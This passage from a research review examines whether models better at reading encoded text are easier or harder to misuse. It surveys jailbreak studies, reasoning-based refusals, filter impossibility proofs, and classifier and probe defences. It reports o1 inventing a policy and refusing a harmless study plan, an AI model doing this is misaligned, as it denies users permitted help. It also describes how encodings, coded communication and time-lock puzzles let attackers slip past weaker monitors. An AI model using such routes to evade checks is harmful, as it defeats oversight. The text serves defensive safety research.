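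The flagship GPT-5.6 model also had no advantage on severe requests over the cheaper, weaker models in its family, Terra and Luna, which scored 0.950 and 0.946. The differences are tiny and could easily be noise. These tests also mostly measure whether a model recognises a request it should decline, and a determined attacker would be a harder test.

### Model size and mixed results

Two studies from late 2026 compared models by parameter count. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) gave 250 harmful requests to each of seven open-weight models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters. One of the five groups of requests relied mostly on encoding. Larger models tended to give fewer harmful answers, with a rank correlation of −0.64 between size and attack success, but the correlation was not statistically significant ($p = 0.12$).

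Niloy and Rahaman conclude that size doesn't significantly predict robustness. That is true of their sample, but seven models are too few to rule out a substantial relationship, because a rank correlation would have to be about 0.79 or stronger to pass the usual test of significance. There were also clear exceptions to the trend. Mistral 7B gave harmful answers to 62.0% of requests, about twice the rate of a Llama model less than half its size. The largest model, Phi-4 14B, gave them to 20.0%, slightly more than two Llama models with 8 billion parameters. On the mostly encoded group, all seven models had rates between 56% and 72%, so any advantage of size came mainly from the requests in ordinary language.

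The scoring is a bigger problem than the number of models. Phi-4 was both the judge and one of the models tested, and it was given only the first 500 characters of each reply. It rated 29.1% of replies as at least partly harmful but only 2.6% as fully harmful. Nobody has properly checked its labels against human ones, and a non-expert who did a preliminary check found much less harm.

Phi-4 ranked Llama 3.1 8B as the second safest model, but a second, simpler judge that looked for stock refusal phrases ranked it as the most vulnerable. The simpler judge missed at least 49 of the model's refusals because they used curly apostrophes and its phrase list had only straight ones. Correcting those cases alone would cut the model's measured vulnerability from 40.8% to about 21%. Because such errors can change the ranking, a correlation across seven models is weak evidence.

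In *JailBound*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 46 models from 13 families and found that mid-sized models were the most vulnerable. Attack success peaked at 14 billion parameters in the Qwen2.5 family, 9 billion in Qwen3.5 and 12 billion in Google's Gemma. They optimised these attacks by computer, separately for each model, with access to its internal workings.

A peak in the middle could arise because a small model fails to follow a complicated attack, while a large one follows it and also works out the malicious purpose. This would resemble the pattern for encoded requests, where models seem most exposed near the limit of what they can read. Wu and colleagues raise a similar possibility but didn't test it, and they warn against treating the result as evidence of a specific threshold. The peaks occur at different sizes in different model families, and models within a family may differ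 in more than size.

The same study attacked closed models with material optimised on a Qwen model. On average, these attacks worked 20.8% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29.5% on GPT-4.1 and 36.2% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 60.6% on the much smaller Qwen3.5 9B. This fits the idea that stronger models resist better, but the closed models may also have had filters around them, and Wu and colleagues couldn't separate the two effects.

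### Why the results differ

The type of attack can change which models look safe. Mistral 7B was easily the most vulnerable of Niloy and Rahaman's seven models, but Wu and colleagues found it the least vulnerable of eleven models of similar size. Llama 3.1 8B ranked as more vulnerable in the second study than in the first. Before optimisation, Wu and colleagues' attack success rates were similar for the two models, at 24.1% for Mistral and 21.4% for Llama. After the stronger of the two kinds of optimisation, they were 50.1% for Mistral and 61.2% for Llama. A capability score can't predict robustness to attacks in general if the order of the models changes from one attack to another.

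Attackers also differ in strength and persistence. In Panfilov and colleagues' study, every attacking model was weaker than the leading closed models it faced and had only 25 attempts per method. A capable target should do well under those conditions. AISI's experts could keep going for hours and change their approach whenever it failed, and they eventually succeeded against every system. With equal success rates, only the time they needed could show that some safeguards were better. The two results can both be correct, because a stronger model may block many casual attempts and still fail against a skilled team within hours.

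Some of the disagreement is statistical. Panfilov and colleagues compared models across a very wide range of ability, which makes a trend easier to see. AISI mostly tests leading systems, which are closer in ability, so other differences between them can more easily hide an effect of capability. The two $R^2$ values also measure different things, since Panfilov and colleagues' 0.83 is for the best result against each target, excluding four exceptions, while AISI's 0.097 is for the average success of attacks from a competition. Parameter counts are an even cruder measure of capability, because a newer model can be more capable than an older one of the same size.

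Uneven safety training probably matters most. Among Wu and colleagues' eleven models with 6 to 9 billion parameters, average attack success ranged from 42.5% to 67.6%, which size can't explain. Attacks succeeded more often against Qwen3.5 9B (63.4%) than against the older and smaller Qwen2.5 7B (50.6%). The early Llama models and the uneven scores of OpenAI's recent releases also suggest that what a developer does to a model can matter more than how capable it is.

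The cleanest way to isolate the effect of capability would be to give models of many sizes the same safety training and then attack them all the same way. Panfilov and colleagues considered this but decided it would be prohibitively expensive and would not represent how companies protect the models they release.

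## Reasoning before answering: decoding a request in order to judge it

Developers can try to use a model's skill at reading disguised requests to improve its refusals. Reasoning models write a chain of thought, a working text that comes before the answer. When such a model gets an encoded request, it can write out what the request means and then judge the plain version. In principle, this avoids the mismatch that Wei and colleagues described, because refusal training covered plain English even though it may never have covered that particular encoding.

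The main argument that interpretive capability protects against misuse is that a model can reason about a disguised request and judge it before answering. In the earlier formula, this reasoning should raise $r$, the chance that the model refuses a request it has decoded. It will often also raise $d$, the chance that the model decodes the request. When it does, the model becomes safer only if $r$ rises enough to compensate.

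### Teaching a model its rules

In *Deliberative alignment* (2024), Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI describe a way to train models to reason about safety rules. They started with a reasoning model trained to be helpful, without any safety data. They gave it prompts with the relevant safety rules inserted above them, and the model wrote reasoning that referred to the rules, followed by an answer. A grading model that could see the rules filtered out poor examples.

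OpenAI then deleted the rules from the prompts and trained the model on what was left. This still included the reasoning about the rules, so the model had to learn the rules to reproduce that reasoning. The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which a grader that could again see the rules rewarded the model's better answers. Nobody had to write or label example answers by hand.

Older methods used written rules, if at all, only to decide which answers to reward. Training gave the model those judgments without the reasons for them, so it had to infer the underlying principles. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (2025) similarly argues that models trained to directly refuse familiar harmful requests struggle with unfamiliar attacks.

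In OpenAI's published example, a user sent an encoded request to o1, an early reasoning model. The user wanted an untraceable way to take payments for an adult website so that the police couldn't find them, and had added instructions meant to make the model comply. In its chain of thought, o1 decoded the question into English and noted that running the website might be legal but that hiding from the police suggested a crime. It then went through OpenAI's policy, concluded that the user was trying to trick it, and refused.

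Without decoding the request, o1 would have had little basis for judging it except that it was encoded. It could have refused all encoded requests or none. Decoding let o1 consider the part that revealed the request's purpose.

OpenAI chose this example, so it doesn't show how often the method works. In the o1 system card, a report on the model's safety tests, OpenAI (2024) also calls it an open question whether a chain of thought accurately reflects a model's thinking. The written decoding might therefore matter less to the refusal than it appears to.

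The system card's broader results compare o1 with GPT-4o, an earlier model that answers without this kind of reasoning. The scores below run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, standard set: no unsafe reply | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Harmful requests, harder set: no unsafe reply | 0.713 | 0.92 |
| Harmful requests with images: no unsafe reply | 0.99 | 0.96 |
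| Harmless requests, standard set: answered | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Harmless requests that sound alarming: answered | 0.924 | 0.94 |
| Harmless requests with images: answered | 0.48 | 0.96 |

On the harder set, unsafe replies fell from about 29% to 8%. o1 still answered slightly more of the harmless text requests, so it wasn't just refusing more of everything. On requests with images, o1 was slightly less safe but refused far fewer harmless requests.

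OpenAI also reports that o1 did much better than GPT-4o on four collections of known jailbreaks, especially on StrongREJECT, where OpenAI scored each request on the most effective tenth of the jailbreaks. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, points out in *On Deliberative Alignment* that people had essentially designed these jailbreaks for models without such training, and he expects new ones that target the chain of thought.

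The comparison with GPT-4o can't show how much of the gain came from reasoning over rules, because o1 differs from GPT-4o in other ways. But the training probably mattered more than general ability, since the smaller o1-mini scored 0.932 on the harder set, slightly above o1.

A model may still need a certain level of ability before written rules help it. In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, Jin, Wu and colleagues tested the approach on open-source models, which typically reason less well. Referring to long, explicit safety codes made these models less helpful and only sometimes less harmful. They suggest training on illustrative cases instead.

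Even a capable model can get its rules wrong. OpenAI ran a monitor over about 100,000 of o1-preview's replies to look for deception. The monitor found 91 in which the model had invented a policy and withheld information because of it. In one example, o1 refused to write a study plan for a university application because it had reasoned that this would be cheating. The monitor wasn't looking for over-refusal, so the true number of such cases could be much higher.

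### What extra thinking time changes

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied how long two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, reasoned. They didn't change either model between settings or give it extra training against the attacks, so differences in safety training can't explain the results.

Many of the tasks had an unambiguous right answer. In one group, the model had to solve a mathematics problem and ignore a marked passage that an attacker controlled. The attacker wanted a particular wrong answer, such as 42 or seven times the correct result. For a given amount of effort, the attacker's success rate tended towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. It also fell to zero in most settings when the attacker had planted instructions in a web page the model was reading.

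Longer reasoning helped against known jailbreaks too. The team tried 35 of them on 60 requests that broke OpenAI's policies, and the models resisted better with almost every increase in reasoning. Attackers with direct access to a model's internals also did worse against longer reasoning, but they could still succeed by strengthening the attack.

On some tasks, the attacks succeeded more often as the model reasoned more, then less often. In one case the attacker wanted the model to give seven times the right answer, which it couldn't work out with very little reasoning. With slightly more reasoning it could, and it reliably ignored the attacker only when it reasoned for longer still. Encoded requests seem to follow a similar pattern across models, which are most vulnerable to encodings they can only just read. If the same holds within one model as it reasons more, a product that allows a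 little reasoning could be easier to misuse than one that allows none.

When an attacking model was free to reword requests for harmful information, it got a reply that the judge counted as harmful within a few attempts, however long the target model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity. Much of the information had legitimate uses, and once the attacker had removed any sign of bad intent, OpenAI's policy often allowed an answer. But the judge compared the reply with the original harmful request. In one case it marked a general discussion of plagiarism as harmful, although nothing in it was illegal.

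They compare the model to a judge and its safety policy to the law. More time helps a judge apply a clear law to a strange case, but it doesn't settle what a vague law means. This suggests that reasoning should help most with requests that are plainly prohibited once decoded. Many encoded requests in published tests are of this kind, because researchers usually disguise blatantly harmful sentences. Real users' requests may be less clearly prohibited, even once decoded.

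Zaremba and colleagues also had 40 people attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without telling them which level they were attacking. The testers continued until they had 20 successful prompts for each level, and the team then tried each prompt at the other levels.

| Reasoning level | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
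| Prompts from other levels that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

A successful attack took about twice as many attempts at the highest reasoning level as at the lowest. The middle three levels hardly differ, and with only 20 successes at each level, small gaps could be due to chance. The testers reached their quota at every level, so longer reasoning slowed them down but did not stop them.

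Later work suggests that reasoning supplements other safety training but can't replace it. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning helped most in models that were already robust, and that model size didn't explain the pattern. Its hypothesis is that reasoning helps more when the parts of an attack resemble the model's training data. Decoding might therefore help by turning unfamiliar text into familiar words, but it would help little if the model doesn't reliably refuse harmful requests in plain text.

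### Encoded requests and newer models

None of these results covers encoded requests separately, and there is less evidence on those. *Don't Command, Cultivate* (2024) found o1 safer overall than earlier models but still vulnerable to one type of encoding. So the ability to decode a request and refuse it, as in OpenAI's example, didn't extend to every type of disguise.

More recent evidence is encouraging but limited. In 2026 Rivasseau demonstrated a full bypass of refusals, but only with reasoning switched off. When reasoning was on, the models wrote the requests out in English and their safety training still worked, as the argument predicts. However, Rivasseau mentions this effect only to explain why reasoning was switched off, and does not measure it.

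Other 2026 results don't settle the matter. GPT-6 Astra's score in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests is a single overall figure for a model that also had new safety training, and the encoded questions that Zhu and colleagues gave to Claude were all harmless. A direct test would give one current model the same encoded harmful requests, and matching harmless ones, at several levels of reasoning.

### Objections

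*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) says that better reasoning lets models decode more complex text, which gives attackers more ways to disguise requests. Models can indeed read more disguises, but a model that has to work through a text to read it will probably write out the plain version along the way, which gives it a chance to apply its rules. The danger is greatest for encodings that a model has learned to read without writing anything out.

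Zaremba and colleagues found that attackers can also interfere with the reasoning itself, sometimes getting a model to think too little or waste its effort. Developers can at least monitor for replies with unusually little reasoning behind them. Unusually long reasoning is also a warning sign, because at all but the lowest setting, attacks succeeded more often in the longest 5% of runs than in runs of typical length. Some of those runs may have been harder cases, but a model that has thought for a long time has not necessarily thought well.

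Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that longer reasoning also made smaller open models such as DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 more robust, as long as the reasoning stayed hidden. When attackers could read the chain of thought, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust. A model may write something harmful in its reasoning before refusing in its final answer, and longer reasoning gives it more opportunities to do so. OpenAI showed ChatGPT users only a summary of o1's reasoning, but anyone running an open-weight model can read all of it.

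Reasoning makes each answer slower and more expensive, so some products do without it, and Rivasseau's experiments show that several commercial models let customers turn it off. Zaremba and colleagues note that developers can adjust the amount of reasoning at the time of use and use more when the stakes are high. Developers can also move the decoding out of the main model. *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (2025) proposes a guardrail that rewrites unusual inputs into a form that safety training has covered well, such as plain English. This could protect a model that answers immediately, but the rewriting also takes time, and it works only if the guardrail can decode the disguised request.

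### Should a model decode harmful text at all?

The argument so far depends on the assumption that decoding is safe and only the answer can do harm. Yet many models refuse even to decode a harmful sentence. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, treat this as a form of over-refusal. They argue that decoding a message is a legitimate task, and that a user who asks what an encoded sentence means hasn't asked the model to do what the sentence describes.

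They asked five models from 2024 to decode harmless texts, harmful requests and harmful answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large could decode very little. The table shows how often the other three recovered the exact text, averaged over four simple encodings. One of the four encodings was unreadable to every model, which lowers all the averages.

| Model | Harmless texts | Harmful requests | Harmful answers |
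|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 71% | 46% | 51% |
| GPT-4o | 48% | 42% | 47% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 19% | 18% |

Safety training only partly explains why Claude decoded harmful requests less accurately than harmless texts, though Maskey and colleagues read this drop as a sign that the training was blocking the task. On one encoding, Claude decoded 99% of the harmless texts exactly but 64% of the harmful requests, and a score for how closely the letters matched fell from 1.00 to 0.70. A fall that large suggests that Claude often wrote something else entirely, probably a refusal. On another encoding, exact decoding fell by a similar amount, from 90% to 58%, but the letter score fell only from 0.99 to 0.92, so most of those failures must have been small mistakes.

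The case for decoding harmful requests seems strong. A question about how to do something dangerous doesn't explain how to do it, and a moderator or investigator may have good reason to want it in plain text. OpenAI takes this view of translation in its tests for o1, which treat translating a question about bomb-making into Spanish as harmless and count a refusal as an error.

Harmful answers are harder to classify because decoding one could produce working instructions. Maskey and colleagues think safety training should keep the model from decoding them. But the user already has the encoded text, and ordinary software can undo a common encoding, so refusing may prevent very little harm. A refusal would matter more if only a capable model could decode the text.

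Maskey and colleagues want the model to notice a harmful input without refusing immediately. It would become more cautious, work out what the user was asking for, and withhold only harmful output. In OpenAI's example, o1 does roughly this in its private reasoning, where it decodes the whole request and decides not to act on it.

Judging the two steps separately would also make tests more informative. If testers ask a model to decode a set of requests and, in a separate run, to respond to them, they can estimate both $d$ and $r$ instead of only an attack success rate that combines them. A model that refuses to decode anything alarming makes the estimate of $d$ unreliable, because a tester who checks only for the correct text can't tell refusals from failures to read.

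## Filters that understand less than the model they guard

A model that decodes a disguised request can refuse it, but a separate classifier can block the request only if it can decode it too. Classifiers have to screen a lot of traffic, so developers usually build them from smaller and cheaper models. AISI pointed out that this could make a more capable system easier to attack, because an attacker might communicate with the model in a language or encoding that a weaker monitoring model doesn't understand.

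This is probably the best argument that skill at reading disguised requests makes misuse inherently harder to block. Whenever a model learns to read a new encoding, a filter that can't read it can miss harmful requests written that way. Preventing this seems to require a filter that reads as well as the model, and such a filter could cost as much to run as the model itself.

The earlier formula for exposure, $E = d(1-r)q$, left out filters. It multiplies the chance that the model decodes a request, the chance that it doesn't refuse, and the usefulness of its answer. Now let $c$ be the chance that a filter can read an exchange the model has understood, $b$ the chance that it blocks a harmful exchange it can read, and $u$ the chance that it blocks one it can't read. Exposure becomes

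$$E = d(1-r)q\,[1 - cb - (1-c)u].$$

The strong model whose refusals hadn't improved had an exposure of 0.624 without a filter. Suppose a filter blocks 95% of the harmful exchanges it can read and none of those it can't. Exposure falls to 0.031 if the filter can read all of them and to 0.328 if it can read half, but stays at 0.624 if it can read none. The developer can lower exposure by raising $c$, the share of harmful exchanges the filter can read, which takes a filter that can read more disguised text. Raising $u$, the share of unreadable exchanges the filter blocks, also lowers exposure and requires no understanding, but it blocks harmless text that the filter can't read.

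### What the impossibility results prove

Two groups of researchers have tried to prove that filters have unavoidable limits. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) starts with computer programs. It uses Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computing which states that no general procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. A filter meant to block all malicious programs and only those has to make this kind of decision, so it must sometimes fail.

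Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, but they note that malicious software is hard to detect in practice too. The theorem also has little to do with weak filters, since it would equally limit a filter that understood everything it read. It only rules out a filter that is always right, so a filter could still catch every malicious program if it also blocked some harmless ones.

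Their second result concerns a model's outputs and does apply to texts of limited length. It assumes the model can apply any reversible disguise the user asks for, and that a disguised harmful answer still counts as harmful if the user can undo the disguise. Suppose two friends have agreed that "nice weather" means "the party is on Friday". Someone who overhears them can't tell whether they are talking about the weather. In the same way, any acceptable answer could be a forbidden one in disguise. Without information about which disguises the user can undo, a filter must therefore block every output or none.

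However, the model has to learn the code, usually from the user's instructions, and a filter that reads those instructions may notice that the user is setting one up. Glukhov and colleagues don't prove an equivalent theorem for inputs, but they argue that when the instructions amount to a program, running them may be the only sure way to find out what they produce. They also note that models often make mistakes when they follow complicated transformations, although tools for running code make this less of an obstacle. They recommend treating the matter as a computer security problem and adding access controls and user monitoring.

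Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, address the difference in ability between filter and model more directly. They consider a filter that checks prompts, runs much faster than the model and can't see inside it. Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a set amount of computation to solve, however many computers work on them at once. In the standard kind, the solver has to find

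$$r^{2^t} \bmod n,$$

which means squaring $r$ repeatedly, $t$ times in all, and keeping only the remainder after dividing by $n$. The person who made the puzzle built $n$ by multiplying two prime numbers, and knowing them gives a shortcut. For example, with $n = 77$, $r = 2$ and $t = 10$, a solver needs ten squarings to reach the answer, 16. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can replace the exponent 1,024 with 4 and needs only two. Real puzzles use numbers far too large for anyone to factor.

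Ball and colleagues show how a time-lock puzzle could hide a harmful instruction inside a prompt that looks innocent. A model with enough time can solve the puzzle and follow the instruction, while a much faster filter can't tell the prompt from a harmless one. If secure time-lock puzzles exist, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts there is some model that attackers could exploit in this way.

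The theorem's main practical limitation is that it only concerns "some model". The model in the proof looks for hidden puzzles and obeys whatever it finds in them, which Ball and colleagues accept is contrived. They argue that weaknesses that once seemed artificial have led to real attacks, including the 2016 theft of more than $60 million in the cryptocurrency system Ethereum. That is a fair warning, but the theorem doesn't show that any deployed model has this weakness.

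Their other theorems cover more powerful filters. Two of these theorems rely on weaker cryptographic assumptions but require the model to cooperate with the attacker. If such a model holds a secret key, no filter that runs in a practical amount of time can pick out the harmful prompts, even if it has more computing power than the model. They also prove that a filter on outputs can fail even when it runs for longer than the model did. That proof assumes that neither the filter nor the model can check directly whether an answer is harmful. The assumption fits cases where the harm is hard to foresee, such as a complex business plan that quietly excludes certain customers. It fits weapons instructions much less well, because an expert can usually recognise those.

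The main theorem doesn't cover a filter about as powerful as the model or one that can see the model's internal workings, so either kind might still work. Ball and colleagues doubt the first is much use. They ask who would make sure that such a filter behaves, and why it shouldn't replace the model. These are good questions about a model that nobody trusts, which is the case the researchers have in mind, but they matter less for misuse by outsiders. A company may trust its model well enough and still want a second system that only looks for harm, so that an attacker has to fool both. Anthropic has tried filters of both kinds.

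### The first Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair of classifiers that screen what goes into a model and what comes out. The "constitution" is a written list of the kinds of content the classifiers should allow and block. For example, it allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas, according to Anthropic's shorter account of the same work, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

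To turn the list into training data, the team had a model without refusal training write requests and answers in every category. They then varied these examples by translating them, rewording them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. Another model invented further attacks. The team also added large collections of harmless text to teach the classifiers what to allow. After every token (a word or piece of a word), the output classifier estimates how likely the full answer is to be harmful, and it can stop the answer partway through.

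The team also trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up coded communication, or to disguise the output so that nobody could understand it without seeing the input. This is a practical response to the theorem about outputs, because a classifier that catches a user setting up a code doesn't need to decipher it.

The first prototype used classifiers built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the filter and the model should have had similar reading ability. In a bug-bounty programme, 183 active participants tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for rewards of up to $15,000. Sharma and colleagues estimate that they spent 4,720 hours on this, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. None of the 113 reports they submitted answered all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would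 give. When the team required detail similar to the unguarded model's, no report had more than five successful answers.

But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. That gave it a big advantage in the contest, but no company could sell a system that refuses so many ordinary requests.

The team then tested a sample of the participants' prompts against different combinations of defences. A model with no refusal training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them. Refusal training reduced this only to 14%, while adding the input classifier reduced it to 2% and adding both classifiers to 0.5%. The 16% figure is low, probably because participants had changed the meaning of many questions to get them past the classifiers. Even so, the classifiers did far more than refusal training to stop these particular attacks.

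A second version used classifiers built from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku to guard a newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet against requests about chemical weapons. The team tested it on 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak attempts, some of which used encoding. The success rate fell from 86% without classifiers to 4.4% with them. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations. The rise was not statistically significant, though it was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

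A filter can be weaker than the model it guards and still stop most known attacks, but its ability does matter. When Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes, the larger ones caught more attacks at the same false-alarm rate. The larger input classifiers also lost less accuracy on kinds of disguise that were missing from their training.

Human attackers, who could adapt, did better than the machine-generated attacks. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a guarded model to the public for a week, and 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got the model to answer all eight in the first five days, but four participants did after that, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic listed the use of encodings to get past the output classifier among the most successful strategies, which is direct evidence that attackers can exploit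 the difference in reading ability between a model and its filter. The attackers had some help, because an automated grader told them when an answer was detailed enough and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week.

### Screening the whole exchange

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) identified two weaknesses in the earlier design. Attackers could scatter a request across a longer text so that the input classifier missed it, or have the model disguise its answer so that the output classifier didn't flag it. Each classifier checked only one side of the exchange, and some answers made sense only alongside the request.

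Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the request as the model writes the answer. Coded language that looks innocent in an answer is easier to recognise alongside the instructions that produced it. The team also built the exchange classifier from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a more capable model than the smaller one used for the earlier output classifier. Either change could have raised $c$, and the tests don't separate their effects.

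This exchange classifier took 50% more compute to run than the earlier pair, so the team put a smaller classifier in front of it. The smaller one screens every exchange and passes on any that look suspicious. Many false alarms are acceptable because it escalates exchanges rather than refusing them. In the final system, this first stage is a check on the main model's internal activity, which uses very little compute, rather than a separate model.

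The table compares the four systems. A serious weakness is a single attack that got a system to answer more than five of eight weapons questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gave. Costs are relative to the first system.

| System | Running cost | Attempts by testers | Serious weaknesses | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
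| Exchange classifier | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Internal check, then classifier | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is large, although some of it came from newer models and better engineering. The final system sent only about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. The refusal rate comes from a month in which the system scored real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without blocking any of it.

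The evidence that the new system is more robust is limited, despite the large number of attempts. It had one known weakness after 198,000 attempts, compared with thirteen after 695,000 for the earlier system. If the two were equally robust, chance alone would produce a gap at least this favourable to the new system about 15% of the time. The systems also guarded different models, and the team changed the questions and rewards partway through.

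The results for universal jailbreaks are somewhat clearer. Testers found four that got all eight questions answered on the first system, after 27 hours on average, and one on the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. They found none on the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. They also found none on the system with a small classifier in front of a larger one, but experts outside the bounty programme later did, with considerable effort and automated tools. The lack of universal jailbreaks on the final system may therefore reflect who tested it as much as the strength of the defence.

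All these tests concerned weapons, where a developer can describe forbidden content fairly precisely. Still, with classifiers smaller than the models they guarded, the systems came to need much less compute and apparently became no easier to attack.

### Borrowing the model's own understanding

As a model processes text, it turns each token into long lists of numbers called activations, which carry what it has worked out so far. The internal check, called a linear probe, multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. If $a_t$ stands for the activations at token $t$, the estimated probability of harm is

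$$p_t = \sigma(w \cdot a_t + k), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $k$. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. Running a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

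A probe this simple couldn't decode anything by itself. But a model that gives a useful answer to an encoded request has already decoded it, and the model's activations should reflect the request's meaning. The probe can use that meaning without being able to read the encoding. As the model gets better at reading, the probe has more information to use, so $c$ should rise along with $d$. For the same reason, the theorem about fast filters doesn't apply. The model in that proof has to recover the hidden instruction before it can follow it, and a filter with access to its activations might detect the instruction at that point without solving the puzzle.

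The probe still has to learn to recognize harm from the model's internal activations. The training labels apply to whole exchanges, but a harmful answer often begins with harmless sentences, and ordinary training would penalize the probe for classifying those sentences as harmless. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave most weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word wouldn't trigger a block.

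On about 7,000 saved exchanges from earlier testing, the probe alone did almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The two together did better than either alone because they tended to make different mistakes. The final system combines both scores for exchanges that reach the second stage, giving the probe slightly more weight.

The team's main results don't separate encoded requests from the rest, so the case for using probes on encoded text still rests mostly on how probes work. Like refusal training, a probe could fail when a disguise leads the model to represent harm in a way that was missing from the probe's training. And if the model understands the words but not what is harmful about them, the probe may have nothing to detect.

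A probe's chances are better if a model produces harmful answers in much the same way whatever the subject or format. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, found evidence that it does. They tested three open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. For each parameter $W$, they calculated

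$$W \times \frac{\partial L}{\partial W},$$

where $L$ measures how unlikely the model finds a known harmful answer. A strongly negative value means that setting the parameter to zero should make the harmful answer less likely. They then set the most important of these parameters to zero, sparing any that also mattered for ordinary tasks. Researchers call this pruning.

They needed to prune only 5 to 10 parameters per million, which is 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. The pruned models gave far fewer harmful answers under several kinds of jailbreak and kept most of their general abilities. Their ability to follow instructions declined most, and they refused more harmless requests. Parameters that the team identified from examples about malicious software also supported hate speech and instructions for physical harm, so different kinds of harmful answer seem to depend on some of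 the same parameters.

The pruned models could still recognise harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them, once the researchers got around their tendency to refuse anything on the subject. This suggests that recognising harm and producing it depend on largely different parameters, so a filter could in principle be good at judging disguised requests without being good at answering them. But pruning doesn't remove the underlying knowledge, and training a pruned model on 30 harmful examples largely restored the harmful behaviour.

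In a small test, Orgad and colleagues sent 150 encoded requests to each model and counted the replies that scored above 0.3 on StrongREJECT's scale from 0 to 1. The share fell from 20.9% to 2.0% for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 17.8% to 3.1% for the larger one. They left out Llama because it couldn't decode the text and dropped a second encoding because none of the three models could read it.

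The result fits the idea that encoded requests lead to harmful answers through the same machinery as plain ones. The evidence is modest, because the unpruned models gave only around 30 such replies each. The scores also don't show whether the pruned models could still decode the requests, so they may have fallen partly because the models no longer understood them. Pruning had less effect on another attack, whose score on the Llama model fell from 0.43 to 0.24. Orgad and colleagues present the work as insight into how models behave, not as a defence ready for use. Nobody has yet shown that monitoring this machinery would catch new encodings.

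Any defence that reads a model's activations needs access to them. A developer can build one into its own hosted model, but an outside company selling filters for someone else's model usually can't, and the theorems still apply to its products.

### What the alternatives cost

A developer that can't or won't rely on the model's internal activity can block text its filter can't read, decode that text before screening it, or screen the model's answers.

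Blocking unreadable text is the cheapest option to run, but most of the harm falls on legitimate users. Programmers often paste encoded data into a conversation, and biologists paste long sequences of letters. A filter that could read only the major languages would shut out people who write in others. Some disguises also look like ordinary text, so the filter wouldn't flag them as unreadable. The strictest version, which Glukhov and colleagues discuss, allows only inputs or outputs from a list approved in advance. That would prevent surprises but remove most of the reasons for using a language model.

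Anthropic's narrower rule against setting up coded communication seems a better compromise, because most people who paste in encoded data aren't asking the model to reply in a private code. The later systems' low refusal rates suggest that developers can train classifiers to look for coded communication without blocking much ordinary work, but those rates cover all refusals and don't show how often programmers were refused.

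Decoding first is better for these users, but the decoder has to read about as well as the guarded model. Running it on all traffic might be unaffordable, but a first stage could choose which exchanges it reads. If that stage escalated 5.5% of traffic, as in Anthropic's final system, and the escalated exchanges were of typical length, a decoder that cost as much per exchange as the main model would add about 5.5% to the total bill. Getting the first stage to escalate the right exchanges is harder than paying for the decoder.

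A decoder may also refuse to decode a request. The automated grader in Anthropic's public test was a Claude model, and it refused to grade about 1% of all submissions and 10% of those for one question. Anthropic concluded that a few of the refused answers would have passed with extra decoding and a grader without refusal training. A developer would probably also want a model without refusal training to decode live traffic.

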